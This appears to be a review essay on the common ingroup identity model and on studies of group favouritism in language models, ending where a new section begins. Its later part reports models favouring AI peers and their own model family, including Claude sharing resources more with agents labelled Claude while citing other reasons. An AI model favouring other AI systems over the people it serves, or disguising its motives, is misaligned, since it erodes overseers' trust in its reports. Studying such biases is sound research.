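Researchers who expect shared discrimination to unite minorities take the idea from the common ingroup identity model, which the social psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed to reduce bias between groups in general. If group boundaries are as easy to draw as the minimal group experiments suggest, they may also be easy to redraw to include outsiders. The model is hardest to apply to a minority and the majority that rejects it.

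### Four ways of seeing two groups

Suppose a company buys a smaller rival and moves both sales teams into one office. The staff may still see two separate teams, or they may come to see one team, two teams within one company, or a room full of individuals. In the model, each of these four perceptions has different effects on how people treat each other.

*Superordinate and Subgroup Identification as Predictors of Intergroup Evaluation* (Stone and Crisp, 2007) lists several things that can shift people towards seeing separate groups as one: cooperation, contact between groups of equal status, supportive institutional norms, similar clothing, a good mood, a shared threat, and taking the other side's perspective. Reminding people of a larger group they already share, such as a school or a nation, can also be enough.

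The reasons for expecting bias to fall come from a 1979 review by the psychologist Marilynn Brewer. She concluded that bias usually consists of liking one's own group more, rather than liking other groups less. When people draw a group boundary, they feel closer to those inside it and about as distant as before from those outside. If they then stop thinking in terms of groups, bias should fall because they like their former fellow members less. Drawing a larger boundary around everyone should also reduce bias, but by making people like the former outsiders more.

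### Merging groups in the laboratory

Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989) tested these predictions in *Reducing Intergroup Bias* on 360 undergraduates in 60 sessions. Each session began with two groups of three in separate rooms. Each group chose a name and then imagined that its plane had crashed in the Minnesota woods in January. It had up to five minutes to agree on a ranking of ten salvaged items, such as a gun and a can of shortening, by importance for survival. The two groups then met under one of three arrangements.

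In the first arrangement, members of the two groups sat in alternate seats around one table, chose one new name for all six and agreed on a single ranking. They could qualify for a $10 lottery by beating another group of six, supposedly meeting elsewhere on campus. In the second, the groups sat on opposite sides of the table, kept their names and competed against each other to qualify. In the third, the six students sat at separate tables with their backs to the middle of the room, used nicknames and competed as individuals.

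Most students saw the situation as the researchers intended. In the merged sessions, 72 percent said it had felt like one group. In the two-group sessions, 80 percent said it had felt like two groups, and in the separate-individuals sessions, 68 percent said it had felt like separate individuals. The students also rated each other from 1 to 7 on how likeable, honest, cooperative and valuable to the discussion they were. The table gives the averages of these four ratings.

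| Arrangement | Rating of own original group | Rating of the other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 |
| Two groups | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 |
| Separate individuals | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 |

The gap between students' ratings of their original group and the other group was about two-thirds smaller in the merged sessions than in the two-group sessions, mostly because students rated the other group higher. The gap was also smaller among the separated students, but they rated their original group 0.41 points lower and the other group 0.19 points lower. Gaertner and colleagues had predicted the lower ratings for the original group but not for the other group.

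Separation did not reduce bias on a different measure, in which each student chose a leader as if the crash were real. Among students who did not choose themselves, unbiased choices would go to someone from the student's original group 40 percent of the time, because two of the five others came from it. The actual figures were 37 percent for the merged students, 53 percent for the two-group students and 54 percent for the separated students.

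The arrangements differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences mattered. For example, only the merged students were told they had won before they rated each other, and winning may make people generous. Gaertner and colleagues replied that winning should then have improved ratings of the students' original groups too, which it did not. They also described an earlier experiment that varied only the seating. Mixed seating made people feel more like one group and reduced bias in the leadership vote, though its effect on liking was less certain.

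This reply does not address the fact that the two-group students were competing for a prize. Competition may have widened the gap between them. If so, the experiment overstates how much merging would help two groups that were left alone. Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1990), in *How Does Cooperation Reduce Intergroup Bias?*, examined whether cooperation works by leading people to see two groups as one. Stone and Crisp cite the experiment as evidence that it does.

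The merged students also had a new opponent, the other group of six. The researchers had moved the group boundary outward rather than removing it, and the experiment does not show how the students would have treated people outside the new boundary.

### Helping

People may rate outsiders more highly without doing more for them. *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*, by Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues, describes a 1997 experiment that tested whether merging groups also affects helping. After a similar merging procedure, participants heard a recording of a woman who was too ill to finish a project, and could offer to put up posters for her. Those who still saw two groups offered to put up an average of 4.83 posters if she belonged to their original group and 2.25 if she belonged to the other. Those in the merged condition offered to put up 3.08 if she belonged to their original group and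 3.92 if she belonged to the other.

Merging therefore removed the bias against the other group. But the two figures in each condition average 3.54 posters without merging and 3.50 with it, so people were no more helpful overall. They helped the other group more and their own group correspondingly less, whereas the theory predicts that members of the original group keep their advantage when others gain it.

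The best-known field study took place outside the University of Delaware's football stadium before a game in 2001 or earlier. Black and White interviewers, each wearing a hat from one of the two competing universities, asked fans whose clothes showed which side they supported to answer questions about food. White fans agreed to 59 percent of requests from Black interviewers wearing the fans' university's hat and 36 percent from those wearing the rival's. For White interviewers, the figures were 44 and 37 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

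The hat clearly affected how White fans treated Black interviewers, even though race was as visible as ever. It is less clear that the hat reduced racial bias, because there was hardly any to begin with. Interviewers in the rival's hat got nearly the same response whether they were Black (36 percent) or White (37 percent). The study also does not show how Black fans respond to a shared identity, because the researchers could not recruit enough of them.

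### Threats to distinctiveness

The students in the 1989 experiment had belonged to their groups for only a few minutes and lost little when the groups merged. People who have belonged to a group for years may value what sets it apart. If someone tells them that they and a rival group are really the same, they may stress the differences.

Hornsey and Hogg (2000), in *Subgroup Relations*, found signs of this among 178 university students in the humanities or in mathematics and science. The experiment drew students' attention to their shared university, the two fields of study, both or neither. Bias between the fields was greatest when only the university was salient, the condition closest to a single shared identity. It was smallest when both were salient. A second experiment with 135 students found the same pattern.

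That experiment also found that how people think about the larger group matters more to members of groups that exist wholly within it. For example, Scots might care more about what it means to be British than British Catholics do, because there are Catholics all over the world.

The threat should be greatest for people who identify strongly with the smaller group. Stone and Crisp cite a 2006 experiment in which bias was high after students were reminded of their university, and students strongly attached to their faculty accounted for this bias. In Stone and Crisp's own first study, 85 British undergraduates read that Britain might merge into a "United States of Europe" and that British people should think of themselves as simply European. They then answered questions about working with British and French people. Students who identified more strongly as British favoured the British more (path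 coefficient 0.43), while those who identified more strongly as European favoured them less (−0.39).

This may be partly a reaction to the wording, because the text also told students to give up "outdated notions of their special status", which is insulting as well as threatening to their distinctiveness. In their defence, Stone and Crisp cited earlier research in which a plain European label had the same effect. But later in the same project, British identification predicted bias whether or not the researchers had drawn attention to Europe, so people who identify strongly as British may favour the British even without a merger to provoke them. European identification reduced bias only when the researchers had drawn attention to Europe, which is good evidence for the original model.

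Gaertner and Dovidio responded to the problem of distinctiveness by giving more weight to dual identity, in which people keep their own group identity and also identify with the larger group. Hornsey and Hogg's results support this, since bias was smallest among students who had both identities in mind. However, students can easily identify with both science and their university. Combining two identities is harder when members of one group consider it disloyal to identify with the other.

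### Whose traits define the larger group

Even people who gladly accept a larger group may disagree about what its members are like. In 1999, Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel proposed that people tend to see their own group's characteristics as typical of the larger group, which they called ingroup projection. The Legacy of European Social Psychology's *Ingroup Projection Model* gives the example of French people comparing themselves with Italians. If they picture a typical European as rather French, Italians will seem like poor Europeans wherever they differ, and the shared identity becomes a standard for judging the other group unfavorably.

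Projection is unlikely to have affected the 1989 experiment, because groups formed minutes earlier have few traits of their own to project. It matters more for nations. Dovidio and colleagues cite evidence that majorities project their values more than minorities do. A White American who thinks of Americans as speaking English at home and going to church on Sunday may sincerely regard a Vietnamese Buddhist neighbour as a fellow American but still see that neighbour as less American.

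The usual remedy is to get people to see the larger group as more diverse. People who see Europeans as diverse have no single standard to judge Italians by, and research on the model has found that they think better of other groups. People who see their own group as less typical of the larger one also project less. Both remedies require the majority to give up the idea that its own ways are the normal ones, which is more than a slogan about unity requires.

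### Harmony and pressure for change

Even when the model works as intended and people like each other more, this warmth may lead members of a disadvantaged group to stop pressing the advantaged group to treat them fairly.

Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009), in *The Irony of Harmony*, created groups with more and less power in the laboratory and had them talk about either what they had in common or how they differed. After talking about what they had in common, members of the weaker groups expected the stronger ones to treat them more fairly, but the stronger groups were less fair than they expected. The researchers then surveyed Israeli Arabs. Those who had more positive contact with Jews thought Jews were fairer, and those who thought so supported social change less.

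The experiment shows that the topic of conversation affected expectations, but one group talked about similarities and the other about differences, so talking about differences may have lowered expectations as much as talking about similarities raised them. The survey measured support for change but cannot show what caused it. An Israeli Arab who already thinks that Jews are fair may have more Jewish friends for that reason. Bu notes that most research on such pacifying effects, often called "ironic" effects, has been correlational.

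A common identity may also make members of the advantaged group less likely to notice discrimination. Dovidio and Banfield (2013), in *Whites' perceptions of discrimination against Blacks*, had White Americans think of White and Black people either as fellow Americans or as separate racial groups, and then consider discrimination against a Black person. In the first of three experiments, those who thought of everyone as American were less likely to recognise subtle discrimination. The second found that this did not apply to blatant discrimination. For example, a manager who sees her staff as one team will still notice a racial slur, but she may not ask why she keeps passing over the same two Black employees for promotion.

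An external threat reversed the first result. This may be because people who face a common enemy see mistreatment of a fellow American as an attack on their own side, though the experiment did not establish this. So a shared identity does not always make people overlook discrimination.

Emphasizing a single American identity also did not make White participants more willing to protest blatant discrimination, but in the third experiment a dual identity did. This result is the best reply to the objection so far, because it suggests that people can care about others as fellow Americans without ignoring how race affects them. The model's proponents have largely accepted the objection to a single identity. In *Included but invisible*, Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues argue that stressing what groups have in common can hold back efforts against inequality, and that people may do this deliberately.

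### Dual identity and the majority's response

In research by Gaertner and Dovidio, majority members tended to prefer seeing everyone as one group, while minority members preferred a dual identity. Dovidio, Gaertner and Saguy (2009), in *Commonality and the complexity of "we"*, attribute this difference to each side's interests. The majority benefits from the existing system and wants to preserve it, while the minority wants to improve its position. A dual identity keeps the groups distinct, which makes it easier to argue that one is treated unfairly, for example that Black Americans are underpaid.

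These preferences affect how people treat each other. In an experiment that Dovidio and colleagues describe, White students at Colgate University watched a recorded interview with a Black student, who was really working for the researchers. After he had made a good impression, the interviewer asked how he saw himself, and the researchers varied his answer. They then measured the viewers' prejudice against Black people in general and how many hours the viewers volunteered for a Black student organisation.

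| How the Black student mainly saw himself | Viewers' prejudice | Hours volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| As a Colgate student | 1.68 | 0.85 |
| As a Black person | 2.24 | 0.25 |
| As a Black Colgate student | 2.47 | 0.30 |
| As a unique individual | 2.32 | 0.55 |

White students responded about as coolly to the dual identity as to a purely racial one. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which the student said he needed help himself because pneumonia had put him behind on a project. Viewers offered to distribute an average of 2.73 posters for him if he saw himself as a Colgate student, 0.57 if he saw himself as a Black person and 0.46 if he saw himself as a Black Colgate student.

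If viewers disliked any mention of race, that could explain much of the difference in helping, but not the prejudice scores, which were also high when the student called himself a unique individual. Viewers may also have expected everyone at Colgate to put Colgate first. The researchers did not test how Black students respond to White students, because someone who says he mainly sees himself as a White person is likely to sound racist. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people dislike any answer that differs from the one they prefer, or only answers that seem to exclude them.

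This is compatible with the finding that a dual identity made White people more willing to protest. In that experiment, the researchers encouraged White participants to think in terms of a dual identity, whereas at Colgate, White participants heard a Black student claim one. White people may welcome the idea as a way to understand society but not when it comes from someone who seems to be asking for recognition. The kind of shared identity that minority members are likely to prefer is therefore also the one that loses them the majority's goodwill.

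These preferences vary from place to place. In Portugal, seeing everyone as one group reduced bias more among Black children, while a dual identity tended to reduce it among European Portuguese children. The researchers suggested that the Black children, many of whose families had recently immigrated from Africa, wanted equality through assimilation, while the European children wanted to remain distinct. Minorities therefore do not always prefer a dual identity, and an intervention that worked in an American college could fail in a Lisbon primary school.

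### Identifying as American and as a person of color

Bu tested the pacifying effect with two panel studies. If a shared identity makes minorities press less for change, those who identify more strongly as American should later be less supportive of policies that benefit minorities. Identifying as a person of color should have the opposite effect, because this group includes other minorities but not White people, so its members can still compare themselves with the dominant group.

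The first panel surveyed 988 Asian Americans in November 2020 and again about three and seven weeks later, when 651 remained. The second surveyed 658 Black Americans and 272 Latinos (292 in the paper's tables) three times around the 2020 presidential election. Bu analyzed both panels with the ordinary cross-lagged model and the random-intercept version. The table gives the random-intercept model's correlations between people's stable levels of identification and of support for each policy or movement.

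| Participants | Policy or movement | American | Person of color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Americans | More liberal immigration policy | −0.23 | 0.45 |
| | Criminal justice reform | −0.19 | 0.30 |
| | Affirmative action | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| Black Americans | Admitting more immigrants | Not significant | 0.27 |
| | No criminal penalties for illegal entry | −0.13 | 0.15 |
| | Black Lives Matter and the 2020 protests | Not significant | 0.54 |
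| Latinos | Admitting more immigrants | −0.38 | 0.39 |
| | No criminal penalties for illegal entry | −0.26 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| | Black Lives Matter and the 2020 protests | −0.39 | 0.48 |

The two kinds of identification clearly correlate with different politics, but the correlations don't show what causes what. Disliking protests may make a Latino feel more American, or conservative views may lead people both to stress being American and to oppose these policies. Bu's results were much the same after controlling for ideology and party, but only in the ordinary model, which fitted the data badly.

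The changes over time give little support to the pacifying effect. In the random-intercept model, when people identified more strongly as American than they usually did, their support for the policies did not fall significantly at the next survey in any group. The ordinary model found a few negative paths among Latinos and one among Asian Americans. The path among Asian Americans was −0.031 for attitudes to immigration, with both variables on a scale from 0 to 1. On that estimate, a person with the highest possible American identification would be only 0.03 points less favourable to immigration a few weeks later than an otherwise similar person with the lowest.

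Identification as a person of color was a slightly better predictor. In the random-intercept model, a rise in this identification predicted greater support for affirmative action among Asian Americans, for Black Lives Matter and the protests among Black Americans, and for ending criminal penalties for illegal entry among Latinos. All three results were modestly significant (p-values between 0.026 and 0.039), and Bu had not preregistered the analyses. Two of the three also concerned policies or movements associated with the participants' own group, so they are weak evidence of solidarity with others. Among Black Americans, identification as a person of color correlated with racial identification at 0.83 to 0.88, so the two measures were nearly the same.

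Neither panel was a strong test, because each lasted less than two months and people's answers changed little in that time. A pacifying effect that builds over years of friendships and civics lessons would not appear in such a short period. More than half of the Latinos had also dropped out by the third survey. Still, Bu cites two preregistered experiments in 2022 as further evidence against a strong effect. In both, describing Black and Latino people as American did not weaken racial solidarity.

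Even a firm negative result for American identification would leave some uncertainty about the cause. Bu points out that Latinos and Asian Americans may associate being American with being White, which ingroup projection by the majority would encourage. If so, this association may weaken support for minorities, rather than the mere fact that the group includes White people. The case for dual identity also depends on people who identify strongly both as American and with a minority. Bu analyzed one identity at a time, so the panels do not show whether these people are any less willing to press for change.

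### How rejection undermines a shared identity

The common ingroup identity model relies on people widening their idea of "us", but according to the rejection-identification model, discrimination leads its targets to identify more strongly with their own group. Anyone who wants to use a shared identity to end discrimination therefore has to create that identity while discrimination still gives people reasons to reject it.

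The national identities that governments usually promote seem especially vulnerable to discrimination, since students who reported it came to identify less with Germany. If classmates tell a student that she isn't really German, she probably won't believe a teacher who says that everyone in the class is.

A defender of the common ingroup identity model can reply that the majority should change first. Most of the evidence for the model's effects on helping comes from White people's behaviour, and the fans at the stadium did not need the Black interviewers to feel any attachment to the university. If majority members see a minority as part of their own group and treat it better, the minority will have less reason to withdraw. This is a good reply, and it makes the model most useful for changing people who discriminate. But their behaviour has to improve as well as their opinions, and Dovidio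 and colleagues cite a correlation of just 0.32 between White people's racial prejudice and their discrimination against Black people.

A shared identity might even make matters worse if only opinions improve. The weaker groups in Saguy and colleagues' study came to expect fairness that they did not receive. Among the Ingrian Finns who moved to Finland, those who met more discrimination than they had expected tended to have a larger drop in Finnish identification. Together, these results suggest that a broken promise of belonging can leave people more alienated, but this is speculative because the Finnish result is a correlation and laboratory groups have no long history with each other.

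A single shared identity could also weaken the modest protection that people seem to get from identifying with their own group. Someone who gives up that identification while the discrimination continues is still harmed but no longer has the protection. People with a dual identity can keep identifying with their own group, but they still need the majority to accept both identities, and the White students at Colgate responded badly when a Black student claimed both.

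The conflict between the two models disappears when the larger group excludes the people who do the rejecting. Foreign students who felt rejected by their university had such a group in "international students," and "people of color" could work the same way. Discrimination by White people would then strengthen this shared identity rather than undermine it, but the identity would not make White people less biased and might even alarm some of them. Bu cites research on how White Americans' belief that minorities act as a bloc relates to support for White identity politics.

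## Experiments on group favouritism in language models

The rejection-identification model assumes that rejected people have a group of their own to turn to. Before asking whether a language model responds to mistreatment in a similar way, it helps to know whether anything functions as its ingroup without mistreatment.

A language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text will continue. Developers call the result a base model and usually train it further to follow instructions and answer as a helpful assistant. That assistant is a persona, the character whose voice and attitudes a model produces in a given context. The same model can also write as a football fan or a medieval monk, so any favouritism in its output may belong to the persona.

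### "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models write sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", 2,000 per model. A second program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers called it ingroup solidarity if the "We are" sentences were more often positive, and outgroup hostility if the "They are" sentences were more often negative.

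The researchers gave 56 of the models only the words "We are" or "They are" to complete. Of these models, 52 showed ingroup solidarity and 50 showed outgroup hostility. The odds of a sentence being positive were 93 percent higher for "We are" sentences, and the odds of it being negative were 115 percent higher for "They are" sentences. The differences in probability are smaller. For example, if 30 percent of "They are" sentences were positive, about 45 percent of "We are" sentences would be.

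Text written by people has the same bias. In large collections of web pages used to train models, "We are" sentences were 68 percent more likely to be positive and "They are" sentences 70 percent more likely to be negative. To test whether training text causes the bias, Hu and colleagues trained several models further on posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The figure for solidarity rose from 86 to 361 percent, and that for hostility from 83 to 550 percent. When the researchers removed the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the posts, a small model trained on the remaining text was about as biased as before the training, or less.

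Models learn from people's writing to describe "us" more kindly than "them", but the "we" in these sentences usually doesn't include the model. A base model continues the text of an imagined author, who could belong to any group. For example, one model wrote about "a group of talented young people", which sounds like a band or a start-up describing itself.

Models trained further as assistants showed less bias. The test may explain part of this difference, because the researchers had to give most of these models a longer prompt that included sentences from the web. Some bias remained in real conversations with users. According to Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias*, the models' "we" sentences were 80 percent more likely to be positive, close to the users' 86 percent. Their "they" sentences were 57 percent more likely to be negative, compared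 with 158 percent for users. On these figures, the models' sentences were much less hostile than the users', although the article treats models and people as similar.

A persona can give a model a more definite group. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned models detailed personas and had them answer test questions. Each model then saw answers from two peers, one with a persona like its own and one with a very different one. When both peers were wrong, models that had first answered correctly switched to the similar peer's answer more often than to the other's. This preference mostly disappeared when the researchers removed the persona descriptions, so it did not come from the wording of the peers' answers. However, a model playing a rural nurse may only be portraying the trust that a rural nurse would plausibly have in someone like herself.

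### Dividing points between groups

Other researchers have repeated the minimal group experiment with agents, which are language models set up to make decisions, often with a memory of earlier events. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) sorted 64 agents into two groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. An agent chose one of 13 columns in a table, and each column showed how many points both recipients would get. In some tables, an extra point for one recipient meant two fewer points for the other. In others, it meant one point or half a point fewer.

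When giving one recipient an extra point takes only half a point from the other, an agent maximising the total will choose a lopsided column whoever the recipients are. Wang and colleagues therefore compared allocations between the two groups with allocations between two members of the same group. In all three kinds of table, agents' choices shifted significantly towards the column that favoured their own group.

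The researchers then told agents that everyone in the other group was human. The agents' choices moved back to the middle columns, and the favouritism was no longer significant in any kind of table. Wang and colleagues concluded that models pick up favouritism from human text but have also learned a norm about treating people well, which holds the favouritism back. This is plausible, because developers train models to be considerate towards people. But agents would make the same choices if they had no favouritism to hold back, for instance because they saw the humans as people they work for and not as a rival group.

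Agents favoured their own group only when the division between agents was arbitrary, not when it was between AI and humans. This is some evidence against the idea that models see AI systems as their own side, because if they did, the division between AI and humans should matter more to them than an arbitrary one.

### When giving costs something

The agents in that experiment lost nothing by favouring their group. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) states that the same is true in every published minimal group study of language models. To see what happens when agents can keep the points, Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models.

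Each of Chen's societies had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded what it gave and received. Each agent then made a series of decisions, with no memory of its other answers in the series. In the costless task, it again split ten points between two others. The costly task was the same, except that the agent could keep some or all of the points.

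Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to the member of its own group minus the points it gave to the outsider. The label effect is how much favouritism increased when agents with no history could see which group each recipient belonged to. The history effect is the further increase when agents could also see the log of the ten rounds. The table gives both effects for eight of the models.

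| Model | Label effect, costless task | Label effect, costly task | History effect, costly task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

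When giving required no sacrifice, GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly everything to its own group on the basis of a label alone. When giving required a sacrifice, the label effect fell to about 2 points for most of the models that had one, and history mattered more. The history effect was positive for 13 of the 15 OpenAI models.

Chen suggests that a model is more likely to act out its group membership when it has no stake in how the points are divided. In support of this, GPT-4.1 mini gave all ten points to one recipient in more than half of its decisions when the prompt said that it would receive nothing either way, but in only 25 percent after Chen deleted that sentence. The model could not keep any points in either version. Models have probably also been trained on many descriptions of minimal group experiments, so a model that is told it is on the Blue team and asked to hand out points may be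 repeating what usually happens in them.

The fall in the label effect is partly arithmetic, however. An agent that keeps eight points and gives the other two to its own group has a label effect of only 2, even though it gave the outsider nothing. In the test of wording, GPT-4.1 mini kept about four points and had a label effect of about 2.6:

2.6 / 6 = 43 percent of the points it gave away

In the costless task, the effect was 6.23 out of 10 points, or 62 percent. The label effect therefore fell by more than half in points but by only about a third as a share of what the agent gave.

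Similarly, history made agents more generous as well as more partial. Without it, most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, and with it they kept at most 2.8. Suppose an agent gives away two points without a history and ten with one, always to its own group. Its history effect is 8, although it is no more partial than before. Chen's figures show that labels alone move fewer points when agents can keep points for themselves, but they exaggerate how much less partial the agents became.

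### What the agents had seen

Chen's other experiments do not have this problem. Chen wrote the logs of the ten rounds instead of letting the agents play them. In the first version, each group favoured itself. In the second, everyone split their points evenly, and in the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, each group generally favoured itself, but the particular member of the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and the particular outsider had been generous. The table gives the agents' favouritism in the costly task afterwards, with negative numbers meaning they favoured the outsider.

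| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy member, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 | −5.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
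| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All 18 models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed. Group labels let them extend that behaviour to strangers, and most of the 13 models that showed the history effect also favoured newcomers with their own group's label. An individual's record can override the group's, as it did for the 11 more capable OpenAI models, but the four smallest still favoured the stingy member of their own group. Chen also uses the models' favouritism towards the other group to answer the suspicion that they are reciting social psychology, because minimal group theory gives an agent no reason to favour the outgroup. This answers the suspicion for the history effect, but the label effect in the costless task could still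 be recitation.

Agents may also have been repaying favours. When an agent's own group favours the other group, its fellow members give it little, so it could be favouring the outsider in response to that treatment. The results for GPT-5.6 Terra fit this explanation well. Its favouritism was −9.01 when its whole group favoured the other group, and almost the same, −8.85, when only the one member of its group had been stingy and the one outsider generous.

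Chen found some evidence that repayment is not the whole explanation. When agents saw only their own past allocations, and not what anyone had given them, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models still favoured their group by at least 4.5 points. Those agents were repeating their own earlier choices, not repaying favours or following the group. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mostly did not repeat themselves, and repayment remains a good explanation for them.

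Whether the agents are conforming, repaying or repeating, their favouritism depends on the log they are shown. This counts against a fixed attachment to the group, because at least some of that attachment should have survived when the group favoured outsiders. But Chen had no human participants for comparison, and people might also feel less attached to a group whose members kept giving their money to the other group.

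GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 divided their points evenly almost every time when they played the ten rounds themselves. Astra did so in 590 of 592 answers. But Astra and Sonnet favoured their own group by more than 5 points after reading a log in which each group favoured itself, so they are not immune to favouritism. Chen's explanation is that in their own games they began with even splits and so never observed any other behaviour. Opus 5.5 is more likely to be immune. It copied generosity to the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own, perhaps because its training discourages taking sides.

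For some models, these results depend on the wording of the prompt. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the history effect for GPT-4.1 mini dropped from 3.77 to −0.10. Nine of the more capable OpenAI models showed a history effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings Chen tried, so the conclusion is better supported for them.

Agents' behaviour in another of Chen's experiments looks more like loyalty. Three groups started with very different wealth, and after ten rounds each agent could move to another group for free and keep what it had. Tajfel and Turner would expect members of the poor group to leave when the boundary is this permeable. But agents on eight of the OpenAI models never moved, and those on six others accepted at most 10 percent of the offers. One explanation they gave was that "members have consistently reciprocated my support", which again suggests repayment.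 When the richest other group invited them, 93 percent of GPT-4o agents moved, but almost none did on several more capable models. These agents had good reasons to stay, since they had not faced the persecution that Chen studied separately.

### Favouring other AIs

Models might still treat AI systems in general as their group. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. Models chose GPT-4's descriptions 89 percent of the time for products, 78 percent for papers and 70 percent for films, while people chose them 36, 61 and 58 percent of the time.

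The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, who could also say they had no preference. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the film descriptions, models and people chose its versions about equally often. The difference between models and people for products is large enough that better writing is unlikely to explain it, unless the assistants were poor judges of product descriptions.

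The researchers never told the models who had written each text, so Yu (2025) objected in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the bias may not come from recognising AI authorship. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the experiment, found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text over other models' text. Models learn from similar material and write in similar ways, so they may just like that style. This preference could still disadvantage people who write their own advertisements, but a model could have it without identifying with a group.

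Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told models who their peers were. They gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the answers of seven peers who all gave the same wrong one. When groups weren't mentioned, models switched from their own answer to the peers' 13.3 percent of the time. The table shows how often they switched when the peers had a group label.

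| Division | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Models followed AI peers more often than unlabelled ones, but they did not significantly discount humans. They may have treated AI assistants as knowing more chemistry than the average person, which would be a judgement about accuracy rather than group identity. This cannot explain why the colour labels had the largest effect, since they are unrelated to knowledge. If models identified with AI systems, the division between AI and humans should have mattered more than the division between Blue and Green.

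Colours also influence people in such experiments, and more strongly than they influence models. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 study in which people went along with an obviously wrong answer 32 percent of the time without group labels, 58 percent when it came from their own group and 8 percent when it came from another. In models, most of the effect of the colours disappeared when the researchers had them reason step by step before answering, though a small effect remained. The models then followed wrong peers from their own group 8.1 percent of the time and from the other group 5.6 percent, neither significantly different from the 6.7 percent without labels.

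### Favouring one's own model family

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) provide the strongest evidence that a real group label matters in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for its own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm others that may have a welfare. Since behaviour cannot establish a motive, they measured only whether models acted as if they had this disposition.

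Cassel and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in seven settings. In one, a reviewer insulted an agent that the model was managing, and the researchers recorded whether the model comforted it. In another, a second agent could not start work unless the model gave up its place in a queue for computing time. On average, Opus 4.8 showed regard in 38 percent of cases, and the others did so in 27 to 32 percent. They also cite 2026 research by Potter and others in which models often protected other models.

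Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than models from other families, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. Averaged over the settings, the difference between own and other families reached 13 percentage points. However, across all five models, Gemini received the best treatment and Grok the worst. Gemini's apparent favouritism and Grok's apparent bias against its own family may therefore partly reflect the two families' reputations among all the models. This does not explain the results for Claude, which favoured its own family in five of the seven settings, although one of those five differences did not reappear when the researchers repeated the test.

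Cassel and colleagues varied the other agent's label separately from the model behind it to find out which one Claude was responding to. In a resource-sharing setting, Claude gave resources 51 percent of the time when the other agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15 percent of the time when it was Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Only the label had a significant effect, so Claude was not responding to a familiar style, unlike the models in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, which may have been.

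Claude rarely mentioned the label when it explained these decisions. If the peer was labelled Claude, it usually said that sharing was efficient, but if the peer had another label, it usually said that it had to focus on its own task. Greater confidence in the peer's ability was probably not the reason, because Claude rated Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as about equally capable. It may still have expected an agent like itself to make better use of the resources or to return the favour.

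The label "Claude" affected sharing even though the model had to give something up to share, whereas labels had almost no effect on Claude Opus 5.5 in Chen's experiments. Either the model versions or the labels could explain the difference, since both varied. An agent learns nothing about its teammates from the label "Blue", but a recent model's training text probably contains a great deal about Claude, much of it about being helpful and considerate. A model that has learned to answer to the name may favour another Claude because it sees it as a member of its own group, or because it has learned to expect good behaviour from anyone called Claude. Asking other companies' models to divide resources between the same labels would help separate these explanations, since those models would know Claude's good reputation but wouldn't share its name.

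## Language models placed in the position of a mistreated group

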